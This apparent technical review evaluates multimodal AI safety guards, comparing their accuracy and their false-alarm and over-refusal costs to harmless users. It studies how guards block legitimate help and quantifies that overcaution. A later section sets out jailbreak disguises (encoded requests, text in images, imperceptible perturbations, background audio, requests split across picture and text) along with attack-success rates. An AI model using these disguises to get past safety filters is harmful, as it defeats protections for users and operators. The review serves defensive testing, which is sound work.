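The user in the sling example means no harm, and blocking the request would leave them with a damaged sling and no advice. JudiAct, the guard from He and colleagues, therefore chooses among four actions: allow, warn, review (ask for clarification or verification) and refuse. In another of their examples, a user asks where the elevator is and sends a picture showing flames and smoke. The right response is to warn the user and explain how to evacuate safely.

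JudiAct first writes three short notes on what the input establishes, what condition affects how to help, and which rule applies. For the damaged sling, it might note that the strap is frayed, that a load would make it dangerous, and that dangerous use calls for a warning. It then compares the notes with the original image, request and rules, and picks an action. It takes a median of 4.47 seconds per decision, slightly less than GuardReasoner-VL 7B.

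On He and colleagues' own benchmark, JudiAct averages an F1 of 75.3 across the four actions for requests, compared with 29.7 for GuardReasoner-VL 7B. Much of that gap arises because GuardReasoner-VL was trained to choose between two answers, while this task has four. When the researchers reduced the task to "proceed" or "withhold" and used GuardReasoner-VL's normal output, JudiAct scored 88.1 and GuardReasoner-VL scored 80.0.

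The groups of four are a harder test. JudiAct labelled the joint risk correctly for all four combinations in 39 of 120 groups, while the general-purpose model it was built from did so in one. JudiAct's 32.5% success rate is about what a guard would achieve if it were right 75% of the time on each combination and its errors were independent.

### Joint-risk results and the cost to harmless users

He and colleagues also measured what reaches the user. They put each guard in front of the same main model and had other models score the answers. The first column below is the share of MM-SafetyBench prompts for which the attack succeeded, so lower is better. SIUO tests joint risk, and its score counts answers that are both safe and useful. MSSBench pairs each request with a safe scene and an unsafe one. Its score averages the accuracy on the two, so a system that treated every scene alike would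 get 50%.

| Guard in front of the model | MM-SafetyBench, attack success | SIUO, safe and useful | MSSBench, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 38.3% | 41.9% | 59.0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 35.7% | 38.9% | 57.9% |
| Shieldstral | 35.3% | 43.1% | 57.7% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 26.2% | 18.6% | 62.1% |
| JudiAct | 25.3% | 43.7% | 64.7% |

Every guard reduces successful attacks on MM-SafetyBench, though Llama Guard 4 barely does. On SIUO, every guard lowers the score compared with having no guard. Most guards can only allow or refuse, which hurts their scores because a refusal is safe but seldom useful. JudiAct can also warn the user, but it still lowers the score by almost four points.

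Placing the guards after the main model does less damage. GuardReasoner-VL then scores 47.9% on SIUO, marginally above the result with no guard, and JudiAct scores 46.7%. A guard that receives the finished answer doesn't have to predict whether it will be dangerous. However, JudiAct stops fewer MM-SafetyBench attacks when placed there, and 29.6% succeed.

Choosing a guard only by its results on harmful prompts can favor one that blocks legitimate help. With GuardReasoner-Omni, 99.96% of the delivered answers on VLSBench, which contains only harmful prompts, were safe, the best result in the comparison. But this guard also blocked the most legitimate help. On MM-SafetyBench++, one of the sets that He and colleagues use to measure helpfulness and sensitivity to context, the score dropped from 78.3% without a guard to 21.0% with GuardReasoner-Omni.

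The best score on MSSBench, 64.7%, is not far above the 50% that a system would get by ignoring the scene. The comparison may also favour JudiAct slightly, because its base model, the main model and one of the judges all come from the Qwen3-VL family.

None of these scores is a false positive rate for harmless pairs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compare seven earlier datasets with user requests, and four of them, including MM-SafetyBench and SPA-VL, contain only harmful requests, so they can't be used to calculate one. Wang, Chen and colleagues designed *Omni-UBench* to measure it. They took sentences that are common in attacks, such as the MM-SafetyBench request for steps, and attached them to random pictures from general-knowledge tests. Neither part is harmful, so every flag is a false alarm. They report that existing guards are substantially oversensitive to the wording, which suggests that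 some guards have learned to react to the benchmarks' standard sentences.

A second test replaces the picture with a blank one of the same size. The guards often still reported a hazard, although the evidence for it had been removed. An operator can repeat this test with just a few hundred flagged pairs whose text is harmless. If the guard still flags most of them with a blank picture, it is relying on the text, and a text guard would do the same job at lower cost.

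### Intent spread over several turns

A user can also spread a harmful request across several messages. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a woman outside a café and asks which street it shows, then asks when the café closes, and later whether there is a bench across the road. Each question is ordinary, but together they may come from someone who plans to follow her. A guard that receives only the latest message has to judge the question about the bench without the photograph or the earlier questions.

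*LLaVAShield*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, introduces a dataset of such conversations. Its developers began with 348 harmful intentions across eight areas and 60 narrower topics, including surveillance. They collected 1,404 pictures from the web, about four for each intention, and had models hold conversations that worked towards the harmful goal. They then selected 756 unsafe conversations for people to check. Wang, Zhu and colleagues list the full dataset at 4,484 entries labelled safe or unsafe, so researchers can use it to measure false alarms as well as recall.

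Safe conversations matter a great deal here because a guard that reads the whole history will detect more apparent signs of harm as the conversation grows. Someone planning a surprise proposal outside the café might ask the same three questions. The most useful hard benign examples would closely resemble a harmful conversation, differing only in an innocent purpose that becomes clear along the way.

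The 756 unsafe conversations come from at most 348 intentions, so many of them share an intention and probably some pictures. A fair test has to put all the conversations with the same intention in either the training data or the test data, not both. Otherwise, the guard can recognise a familiar intention without following how it develops.

The conversations also start from a harmful intention that the researchers chose. A real user may start without one or drop it halfway, and it isn't obvious which turns a guard should flag in those cases.

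To screen conversations like these, the operator has to send the guard the earlier pictures and text, which makes each check slower and more expensive as the conversation goes on. Replacing old pictures with captions would save money, but the caption of the first photograph might mention only a café. When testing such a guard, the operator should record the turn at which it first flags each conversation, because a flag can't prevent a harmful answer that the main model has already given.

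## Whether safety training on one kind of input carries over to another

Labelled examples of harmful text are plentiful, but labelled recordings, videos and image-text pairs are scarce and expensive to produce. Developers would need far fewer of them if a guard trained on typed prompts could also recognise harm in speech and pictures. The most direct experiment suggests that much of this training carries over, provided the underlying model can already interpret speech and pictures. The evidence that it carries over to joint risk is much weaker, and nobody seems to have tested whether it carries over to harm that lies in a voice or a sound.

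### The training behind OmniGuard-7B

Zhu, Wen and colleagues built OmniGuard-7B from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a general-purpose model that takes text, images, video and audio. They gathered existing safety datasets in which each example is labeled safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, with the categories it violates. They report more than 210,000 examples in total, but the counts they list add up to about 250,000. Of the listed examples, about 60% are text, 24% video, 9% audio, 6% images and 1% image-text pairs.

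Another model then wrote a critique of each example. It was given the correct label and categories along with the content, so it only had to explain the verdict. For audio, this model was Kimi-Audio-7B, which had an F1 of just 37.5 when it judged the natural speech clips in MuTox on its own. Supplying the label lets a model that classifies poorly write critiques for training, but some of its explanations may sound reasonable and still miss what made a clip toxic.

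Training adjusted all the model's parameters to make it produce the label, the categories and the critique. Most of the improvement came from the labels. A version trained on labels alone gained between 9 and 18 points of average F1 over the untrained model, depending on the medium. The critiques added only one or two points, for example raising average F1 from 74.0 to 75.2 on images and from 63.7 to 65.8 on audio.

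### Leaving one medium out

To test whether safety training carries over, the team trained four more versions of the guard, each without examples from one medium. They tested each version on the medium left out of its training ("unseen") and on the three included in it ("seen"), so each seen score appears to be an average over three versions. The first column of F1 scores below comes from the paper's main results and shows the model's performance before any safety training.

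| Medium | Before safety training | Unseen | Seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 84.7 | 88.1 |
| Images | 56.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Video | 66.5 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 65.1 | 64.6 |

Safety training on media other than images raised F1 on images by about 20 points, and adding labelled images raised it by less than two more. For video and audio, training on the other media raised F1 by about 10 points, and adding labelled examples of the medium itself raised it little or not at all.

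The paper gives average F1 scores of 81.8 for seen media and 79.4 for unseen media. Those averages leave out audio, although the accuracy averages in the same table include it. With audio added, the F1 averages fall to 77.5 and 75.8, and the gap between them narrows from 2.4 points to 1.7.

The text figures are harder to accept. In the main results, the finished guard has an F1 of 77.2 and an accuracy of 88.0% on text, while the leave-one-out table gives an F1 of 88.1 and an accuracy of 80.1%. The leave-one-out table may have the F1 and accuracy columns swapped for text. If so, F1 on text is 80.1 when the guard has trained on text and 77.4 when it hasn't, and the gain over the untrained model is about 11 points, not 18.

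Other figures don't match either. The guard that never trained on labelled images scores 76.8 on images, while the finished guard averages about 75. The accuracy on seen audio is 92.2%, about ten points above the finished guard's. These discrepancies are as large as the gaps between seen and unseen media, so it would be unwise to rely on a gap of two or three points. The improvement over the untrained model is much larger and harder to attribute to such discrepancies.

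### What "unseen" means

Qwen2.5-Omni could already process all four media before the safety training began. The guard trained without the audio examples could still recognize speech, and lacked only labels showing which recordings were harmful. It was like a bilingual moderator who learns the rules in English and then reviews posts in Spanish. The result does not help an operator whose guard accepts only text, because more training on text would not enable that guard to process recordings.

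The "unseen" media also overlap with the media used in training. A guard trained on 60,000 videos but no photographs has still learned from many images, since each video is a sequence of them. The researchers don't say whether they also removed the image-text pairs when they left out images.

Half of the audio test consists of prompts from WildGuardMix, a text dataset, converted to speech by a generator. The guard without audio training had learned from nearly 87,000 typed prompts from the same dataset, so this half tests it on familiar kinds of request in a new form. That is a useful test for an assistant that answers spoken questions but a weak one for a voice chat service.

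The other half of the unseen audio is MuTox, but the paper gives only a combined score. If the guard trained without labelled audio matched the finished guard's 87.8 on spoken WildGuardMix prompts, its F1 on MuTox must have been about 42, up from 30.8 before safety training. So this training seems to have helped with natural speech too.

Much of that gain probably came from fewer false alarms. The untrained model's scores on MuTox imply that it flagged about 85% of the toxic clips and 74% of the harmless ones, while the finished guard flagged about 57% and 21%. Learning not to flag harmless inputs may be one of the easier skills to transfer from text to speech.

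### Typed examples help with spoken requests

In the audio row, the guard did slightly better without labelled audio than with it. Zhu, Wen and colleagues attribute this to the version trained without the text examples, which did worse on the spoken WildGuardMix prompts and lowered the seen average. If the other two versions in that average matched the finished guard's 65.8 on audio, this one scored about 62. The whole drop would come from the spoken prompts, where scores would be about seven points lower.

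That version had still trained on 10,000 spoken prompts, so the missing typed examples evidently mattered. A developer with a large text dataset should therefore include it when training a guard for speech. However, leaving out text removed more than half of the training examples, so part of the loss may reflect the smaller dataset. A fairer test would remove the same number of examples each time.

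The finished guard also became more accurate on tests of text with video and text with audio, even though it had trained on image-text pairs but on neither of these combinations. The version trained only on labels got worse on both tests, which is the clearest sign that the critiques helped. These results need some caution, because a guard can score higher on tests that contain only harmful inputs by flagging more of everything.

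### A classifier on the model's internal representations

*OMNIGUARD* (May 2025), by Verma, Hines and colleagues, is a different project with almost the same name. It adds a small classifier to the main model instead of training a large guard. At each layer, a language model computes a vector for every token, and these internal representations can be similar for inputs that mean the same thing in different languages or media. A classifier trained on such vectors may recognise a harmful request whatever its language or medium.

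The method first has to find the layer where the vectors depend most on meaning and least on form. Verma and colleagues collect pairs of inputs with the same meaning, such as an English sentence $e_i$ and its translation $l_i$, and average the vectors of each input into one. They then compute the cosine similarity of these averages, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The U-Score of a layer is the average similarity of matching pairs minus that of mismatched ones:

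$$U = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \cos(e_i, l_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, l_j)$$

If sentences and their translations have an average similarity of 0.8, and unrelated sentences have an average of 0.3, the U-Score is 0.5. Subtracting the second average matters because in some layers all vectors are similar, whatever the sentences mean.

For text, the best layer in Llama 3.3 70B was layer 57 of 81. For images, the researchers matched pictures with captions in Molmo-7B and chose layer 22 of 28. For speech, they matched recordings with transcripts in LLaMA-Omni 8B and chose layer 21 of 32. In each case, they trained a network with two hidden layers to label the chosen layer's vectors as harmful or harmless, and left the main model unchanged.

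The classifier's accuracy depends on which layer it uses. On four tests of toxic text, it was 73.4% accurate with layer 57, 64.4% with layer 10 and 59.1% with the last layer. However, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83 to 99 on three text benchmarks using only the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Its classifiers have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the number in Llama. The last layer may have done worse in the first study because many of the prompts there were translations, and a model's final layers prepare words in a particular language.

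### From one language to another

The May 2025 work properly tests transfer only between languages. Verma and colleagues translated 2,800 English examples into 52 other natural languages and 20 artificial encodings, and trained on about half of these versions. They report an average accuracy of 86.2% across the 53 natural languages, including English. On seven translated benchmarks, accuracy was 84.9% over all languages and encodings and 81.9% over those left out of training. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard that the researchers fine-tuned on the same languages, reached 75.1% on those left out.

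Most of this accuracy is recall, the share of harmful prompts flagged, because five of the seven benchmarks must contain few harmless prompts. One guard in the comparison flagged almost nothing, and it was about 0% accurate on those five and about 50% accurate on the other two. OMNIGUARD (May 2025) scores 87 to 90% on the five harmful sets but 75 to 77% on the two mixed ones, where guessing would give about 50%.

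The classifier also tended to be more accurate in languages that the main model, Llama, handles well. Verma and colleagues measured Llama's ability in each language by asking it to judge whether translated film reviews were positive or negative. The pattern would be expected if safety knowledge carries over through the model's general understanding. That understanding also limits the classifier, which can't find a harmful request in the vectors if the model hasn't understood it.

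### Its results on pictures and speech

The image classifier was trained on about 3,500 image-text pairs and the audio classifier on computer-generated speech, so their results don't show that safety training on text carries over to other inputs. The U-Score makes it plausible that a classifier trained on typed prompts would work on spoken ones, but the researchers did not test this.

Average accuracy on images was 88.3%. As the paper describes them, all 11 image tests consist of harmful prompts, so this figure is also recall. The training data had about six harmful pairs for every harmless one, and all the harmless pairs came from a single general-knowledge test. A classifier that only learned to recognise that test and flagged everything else would get a perfect score on the image tests.

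On speech, the classifier averaged 93.1% across nine tests. Six of those also exist as typed English, and the averages on those six are 93.1% for speech and 92.0% for text. But on Toxicity Jigsaw, the only one of the six that mixes harmful and harmless material, the score drops from 93.2% for text to 82.0% for speech. The other five contain only harmful requests, so they can't show whether the audio classifier raises more false alarms.

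False alarms are a known weakness of classifiers like this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes, the simplest kind, on typed prompts. On an independent set, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The decision threshold that suited one dataset didn't suit another, so an operator would have to choose a new one using its own traffic.

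In the same paper, across four families of models, a probe trained on a base model separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well on two successors, a chat version and a reasoning version, as on the base model. An operator may therefore be able to keep the same probe after some model updates, though it should test the probe again first.

### Applying text training directly to pictures

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) came closer to the missing experiment in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. They calculated a refusal direction by taking the average vector for typed prompts that a model refuses and subtracting the average for those it accepts. The model tends to refuse inputs whose vectors point in that direction. They then strengthened this tendency in three models and gave them safe and unsafe images to caption.

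In most layers, the models refused more unsafe images than safe ones, so something learned from text alone carried over. But the vectors for safe images also pointed strongly in the refusal direction. In one layer of Gemma 3, the method made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images. The vectors seem to have a component that resembles refusal but comes only from the input being a picture.

D'Incà and colleagues found a correction that takes little compute. They gave the model meaningless, randomly coloured images and averaged the resulting vectors. Subtracting that average from a real image's vector removed much of the shared component, and safe and unsafe images then separated better. A safety classifier trained on typed prompts would probably need a similar correction to screen pictures. Without one, it might flag nearly every picture or none.

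Recordings also shift the vectors. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared typed inputs with multimodal versions that had the same meaning. In the model they plotted, images moved the vectors furthest from the text. The larger the shift, the more the vectors for harmful inputs that the model refused overlapped with the vectors for those it answered. Subtracting the estimated shift made the models refuse more harmful inputs, which suggests that the shift had weakened the effect of the safety training without removing it.

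They also found that safety training on images and text can make a model less safe on video. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a smaller version of the model behind OmniGuard-7B, on VLGuard, a safety dataset of images and text. The share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer fell from 82.1% to 34.1% for images and from 56.6% to 37.4% for audio, but rose from 65.6% to 72.8% for video. Training on another image dataset, SPA-VL, raised the video figure to 88.6%.

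This seems to contradict the leave-one-out test, in which OmniGuard did well on video without video labels. One possible reason is that recognising harm is easier than refusing to help with it. Another is the difference in training data, since the OmniGuard version without video had still trained on text, images and audio. *SafeNexus* (2026) fits the second explanation, because a safety adjustment based on the same three media also reduced successful attacks through video. *SGM* (2025) applied an adjustment learned from text alone to an image-text model and found that the adjustment tended to cut answers short. A developer who can't label every medium should probably train on as many as possible.

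### GuardReasoner-Omni

GuardReasoner-Omni also starts from Qwen2.5-Omni, in versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Zhu, Liu and colleagues assembled 181,000 training examples across all four media. Larger models wrote the reasoning, a judge model checked it for errors and gaps, and the model that wrote it revised the faulty parts. The team discarded examples that still failed after three attempts.

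After ordinary supervised training on these examples, the team used reinforcement learning on hard cases. To find them, the team had the guard answer each training example eight times and kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The guard would learn little from examples it always gets right, and those it always gets wrong may be mislabeled or too hard for it.

The guard labels both the prompt and the main model's reply, and it earns half a point for each correct label. If both are correct, the team subtracts a penalty for answers longer than 250 tokens:

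$$\text{reward} = 1 - 0.4 \times \tanh\left(\frac{\max(0,\, L - 250)}{250}\right)$$

$L$ is the length of the answer in tokens. A 500-token answer with both labels right earns 1 − 0.4 × 0.76, or about 0.70. The penalty never exceeds 0.4, so a long answer with both labels right always earns more than an answer with only one right. Answers with an error have no length penalty, so the guard can reason at length about difficult inputs.

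The reinforcement learning mainly saved time by shortening the model's answers. The 3B model's average answer fell from 278 tokens to 177, while its average F1 on prompts rose only from 85.3 to 86.2.

The table compares average F1 on prompts with that of Qwen3-Omni-30B, a larger general-purpose model without this safety training.

| Medium | Qwen3-Omni-30B | GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B |
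|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 76.9 | 83.8 | 82.0 |
| Images, with or without text | 47.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| Video, with or without text | 45.4 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Audio, with or without text | 83.6 | 85.9 | 86.0 |

The team trained the guard on all four media together and reports no version with one left out, so these scores can't show whether training on one medium carries over to another. But they show that a guard can learn to screen pictures and speech without losing much accuracy on text. The 3B model scores 83.8 on text, within a point of the highest score in the comparison, which Qwen3Guard reached in its best setting.

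The image average, again weighted by benchmark size, overstates the guard's performance. Nearly half of the prompts come from SPA-VL, where the 3B model scores 99.3, and the guard also trained on examples from SPA-VL. On the three tests of images without text, the 3B model averages 76.9, barely above the 75.6 of the older GuardReasoner-VL 7B. Its large lead comes from image-text pairs. In a live pipeline, this guard also blocked more legitimate help than any other in the comparison by He and colleagues.

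Safety training adds only about two points on audio. The general-purpose model already scores between 82 and 100 on the four tests built mostly around written or synthetic requests, so there is little room for improvement. On MuTox, the general-purpose model scores 35.2, and the trained 3B guard reaches only 42.2.

The results on video are the opposite. On UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance footage that includes crimes, the general-purpose model has an F1 of 0, while the trained 3B guard scores 89.6. The general-purpose model probably scores 0 because the footage comes without a request, which is also the likely reason for Llama Guard 3 Vision's results on photographs.

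### What the three approaches cost

The cheapest of the three to run is the small classifier, which reuses vectors that the main model has to compute anyway.

| Guard | Labelled training data | Extra work for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | 210,000 to 250,000 examples with critiques | A separate 7B model writes a label and a critique |
| OMNIGUARD (May 2025) | 2,800 English examples for text, plus translations; about 3,500 pairs for images | A small classifier labels the main model's vectors |
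| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 181,000 examples with written reasoning | A separate 3B model writes about 177 tokens |

On the AdvBench test set, the small classifier took 0.04 seconds in total. DuoGuard, the fastest separate guard in the comparison, took 4.85 seconds, and Llama Guard 3 took 87 seconds. The 0.04 seconds excludes the main model's processing. Unlike a guard placed in front of the main model, the small classifier can't label a prompt until the main model has processed it through most of its layers.

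The small classifier also needs access to the main model's internal vectors. A company has this access if it runs an open model on its own servers, but usually not if it uses a closed model through an online service. The classifier also gives no explanation, so a reviewer can't check why it made a decision.

OmniGuard-7B and GuardReasoner-Omni both work alongside a closed model, but generating text makes them slower. GuardReasoner-Omni has to finish its reasoning before it reaches a verdict. OmniGuard-7B's published format puts the label before its critique, so an operator could probably act on the label and skip the critique when speed matters.

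### Which harms should carry over

"Tell me how to do the Benadryl challenge" means the same thing typed, spoken or written on a photographed note. A model that understands all three forms needs little more to treat them alike, and the experiments with spoken prompts and other languages support this. For requests that users could have typed, a developer should be able to train mainly on text examples, plus a smaller number in each new medium. For speech, the developer could instead transcribe the audio and screen the text.

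Sounds such as screams and gunshots have no typed equivalent. Text examples might teach a guard that violence is harmful, but not how the product should treat a recording of someone in distress. They also can't teach a guard to tell a child's voice from an adult's. The audio tests for OmniGuard-7B and GuardReasoner-Omni have no separate scores for screams or children's voices, so good overall results don't show how well the guards handle either.

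Safety training doesn't reliably carry over to risks that come from combining inputs, even when the model understands both inputs. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) paired one unsafe image with two versions of the same request, one openly harmful and one innocently worded. In two recent models, the internal representations of these pairs were close in meaning but far apart in their tendency towards refusal. The models had apparently recognized that the requests were similar, but their safety training made them respond mainly to the harmful words. More text examples of the usual kind would probably strengthen that habit, so developers need training examples that pair harmless words with an image that makes the combination harmful.

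An operator can test how much carries over in its own guard before paying for more labels. It could start with 300 harmful and 300 harmless typed prompts that the guard labels correctly, and have people read them aloud and write them out by hand. It could then run the guard on the recordings and on photos of the notes, and count how many labels change. If few do, the labelling budget is better spent on sounds, voices and risks that arise from combining inputs than on more recordings of ordinary requests.

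## Testing the screen on disguised inputs

A guard that flags a harmful request read aloud or written on a note may miss the same request when it is disguised. People have long reworded typed requests to get past text guards, and images and audio give them more ways to disguise a request. A guard's recall on undisguised inputs doesn't predict how many disguised ones it will catch, so an operator has to test each kind of disguise separately.

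### Four kinds of disguise

The simplest disguise is to put the request in an image or audio, which the text guard can't read directly, as in the photographed Benadryl request. OCR or speech recognition can recover the words for the guard to check. A disguise that is harder to detect encodes the request, so the extracted text looks meaningless until the main model decodes it. A guard on the main model's reply can help here, because the harmful content usually appears there undisguised.

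Another disguise alters a picture or recording so slightly that people don't notice. A classifier works on numbers, and many tiny changes to them can add up to a different label. Testers can blur or compress a copy of the input and compare its label with the original's, since an ordinary photograph should keep the same label after a little blurring. For speech, the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes comparing the transcript of the whole recording with transcripts of its parts, and cross-checking the output of several models. Changes that anyone can hear, such as a different accent or emotion, can also get a request past a guard trained on too narrow a range of voices. Testers can check for this by trying the same sentence in many voices.

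A harmful message or sound can also play in the background of harmless speech. A speech recogniser may transcribe only the clearest voice, and it leaves out sounds that aren't speech, so the transcript looks harmless. The operator can separate the voices and sounds before screening them, or use a guard that takes the full recording.

Finally, a user can split a request between a sentence and a picture or recording. This is a joint risk, so the guard needs to receive all the inputs together.

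### The same guards against different disguises

In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested 13 separate defences with GPT-4o as the main model. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was harmful, followed the request and gave a fair amount of detail. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with each of three guards screening the input, so lower is better.

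| Disguise | No guard | LlavaGuard | Llama Guard 4 | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words written in the picture | 9.7% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Distracting pictures | 23.0% | 21.4% | 21.6% | 19.1% |
| Encoded request | 56.6% | 56.3% | 55.7% | 55.6% |
| Request divided between picture and text | 12.9% | 12.1% | 1.3% | 3.0% |

Llama Guard 4 stopped about 90% of the divided requests that would otherwise have succeeded, but fewer than 2% of the encoded ones. A single average would hide that difference. The 90% figure is surprisingly high for a guard that missed most harmful image-text pairs in earlier tests. LlavaGuard, which classifies images, caught very few of the same divided requests, so the sign of harmful intent was probably in the text or in the combination of text and image.

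GPT-4o already avoided giving a usable harmful answer to about 90% of the requests written as words in pictures. The table doesn't show how many of those the guards would also have flagged, so the small improvement from adding the guards doesn't mean that they missed nearly all such requests.

Checking the reply helped against encoded requests, but only with some guards. MLLM-Protector, which detects and rewrites harmful replies, cut the attack success rate from 56.6% to 0.3%, and Llama Guard 3 cut it to 19.9%. ShieldLM, which also checks replies, left it at 56.3%.

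The input guard QGuard let only 0.1% of harmful encoded requests succeed. But the comparison included no harmless encoded messages, so it's unclear whether QGuard detected the harmful content or flags anything in that format.

A defence built for images can also miss disguised requests that are typed. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* reports tests of two such defences on Qwen2.5-VL. One cut the success rate of an image-based attack from 97.5% to about 22%, and the other cut it to about 13%, but two text-only attacks still succeeded between 46% and 58% of the time. An operator who adds an image defence therefore still needs to test typed prompts.

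### SALMONN-Guard and mixed sound

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, built a guard for recordings in which harmful and harmless material occur together. SALMONN-Guard starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the same model as OmniGuard-7B, and takes speech, other sounds and typed text. It covers three situations:

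- harmful speech that overlaps with harmless speech
- harmful sounds, such as sexual ones, behind harmless speech
- a conversation with harmful content, sent with an innocent-looking typed question about it

When the input is only a recording, the guard can output "harmful" or "harmless". When the recording comes with text, the guard writes a refusal if the request is harmful and otherwise lets it through to the main model.

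The training set has about 10,000 examples, 8,545 harmful and 1,828 benign. More than three quarters of the harmful ones are overlapping speech. After training the guard on the whole set, the team trained it further on conversations, which were particularly hard for it to learn.

To avoid testing the guard on familiar requests, the team did not take test prompts for any type of attack from the benchmark that inspired the training prompts for that type. The guard had still trained on all three types, so the main test measures how well it handles new requests in familiar disguises.

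The first three rows below show the share of harmful inputs that each system failed to identify or refuse.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, before guard training | SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping speech | 37.3% | 99.8% | 12.9% |
| Harmful sound behind speech | 88.6% | 100% | 5.2% |
| Conversation with a typed question | 63.9% | 87.0% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on harmless recordings | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0% |

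SALMONN-Guard's overall miss rate is 11.3% in the paper's results table but about 20% in its abstract. The three separate results combine to give 11.3% if the test has 1,364 conversations and 717 recordings with harmful sounds, but the table's caption has those two counts the other way round.

Most of the guard's failures on conversations were confused replies, and it gave harmful help in only 2.2% of cases. That difference matters less for a guard than for a model that answers users. If the software blocks a request only when the guard refuses, a confused reply still lets the request through, so the overall failure rate of 14.1% is the better estimate of what the guard would miss.

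SALMONN-Guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings, even though it trained on nearly five harmful examples for every benign one, which could have made it flag too much. This is encouraging, but the control set seems easy. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which detected almost nothing, also did well on it. The harmless recordings correspond to the two tests with overlapping sound, and none of them are conversations paired with typed questions. A user might record a bank's advice on avoiding fraud and ask, "How do I do what she suggested?" Nobody has shown that SALMONN-Guard would allow this request, and it is worth testing because the guard had extra training on conversations.

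The team also tried two types of attack that were absent from the training data. In 246 examples with harmful speech inserted into other audio, SALMONN-Guard missed none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4%. In a test with edited speech, SALMONN-Guard missed 3% and Gemini missed 23.0%. These results are better evidence that the guard can handle new disguises, although this comparison has no harmless recordings either.

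Some of these inputs may not need an audio guard. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tried transcribing recordings with Whisper as a defence for the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio. This reduced unsafe answers on the harmful conversations from the SALMONN-Guard benchmark from 42.5% to 3.2%. When the speech in a conversation is clear, its harmful words remain in the transcript. But transcription barely helped on a second benchmark and raised unsafe answers from 16.7% to 31.1% on a third, so an operator can't assume it works for every disguise.

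### Cleaning the input

Input purification changes a picture or recording before the model processes it, to try to destroy any hidden alterations. It doesn't label the input as safe or unsafe, so it complements a guard but can't replace one.

Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *UNIGUARD*, developed an early version for models that take pictures and text. They searched for a faint pattern of pixel changes that made a model less likely to produce sentences from a collection of harmful text. UniGuard adds this pattern to every incoming picture. It also adds a short text to the prompt, either a string found by a similar search or a plain instruction to avoid harmful content.

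The table compares UniGuard with simpler methods on the image-text model LLaVA 1.5. The middle column shows how often the model produced abusive language when given altered pictures with provocative text, and the last column shows its accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 82.0% |
| Blurring | 39.0% | 80.1% |
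| Compression | 37.7% | 78.1% |
| DiffPure | 40.4% | 41.2% |
| UniGuard, with searched text | 25.2% | 81.8% |
| UniGuard, with plain instruction | 25.7% | 77.2% |

Ordinary blurring stops more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and reduces accuracy only slightly. UniGuard improves on blurring by 13 or 14 points. DiffPure adds noise to the picture and then restores it with an image-generating model. This process evidently removes details that harmless users need.

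UniGuard's benefit depends heavily on the disguise. In the GPT-4o tests by Jia and colleagues, it cut the success rate of attacks with distracting pictures from 23.0% to 3.5%, but that of attacks with encoded requests only from 56.6% to 49.5%. The faint pattern that UniGuard adds to a picture doesn't stop the main model from reading an encoded request.

Later methods vary the changes made to an input or try to restore a clean version of it, which is called purification. *SmoothGuard* (2025) adds random noise, generates several answers and groups similar ones to filter out those affected by an attack. It can in principle add noise to audio too, but its published tests use pictures. The speech defence AudioPure applies an image-restoration method like DiffPure's to sound. *CoDefend* (2025) notes that purification works with different main models and takes little computation compared with retraining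 them, which makes it attractive for a live product.

An operator should test purification on inputs where small details matter, such as a photograph of a medicine leaflet or a quiet voice on a poor phone line. Cleaning these too aggressively could change the answer a harmless user receives, with no refusal to alert them.

### Holding out whole classes

A guard can learn the typical look or sound of a disguise without learning to recognise the harm behind it. A developer can check for this with a leave-one-out test like the one for OmniGuard-7B, but leaving out a class of disguise instead of a medium.

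Liao and colleagues used a similar method, leaving one benchmark at a time out of training. Their defence, AEGIS, works inside an audio-language model. A small classifier reads the model's middle layers, and if it detects a risk, it activates extra weights that alter the later layers so that the model is more likely to refuse. Across six models, AEGIS cut unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% when its training included examples from the tested benchmark, and to 2.6% when it did not.

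Some differences are much larger than that average. On one benchmark, the model Voxtral Small gave unsafe answers to 22.8% of inputs without AEGIS, 0.6% with AEGIS after training on that benchmark, and 13.2% with AEGIS but without that training. An operator who saw only the 0.6% result would greatly overestimate how well AEGIS protects Voxtral Small against a new disguise.

Someone who buys a finished guard can still write new inputs to test it, even though they can't choose its training data. Young (2025) did this for ten text guards in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on public prompts but 33.8% accurate on 145 new ones, many of which presented harmful requests as business or research tasks.

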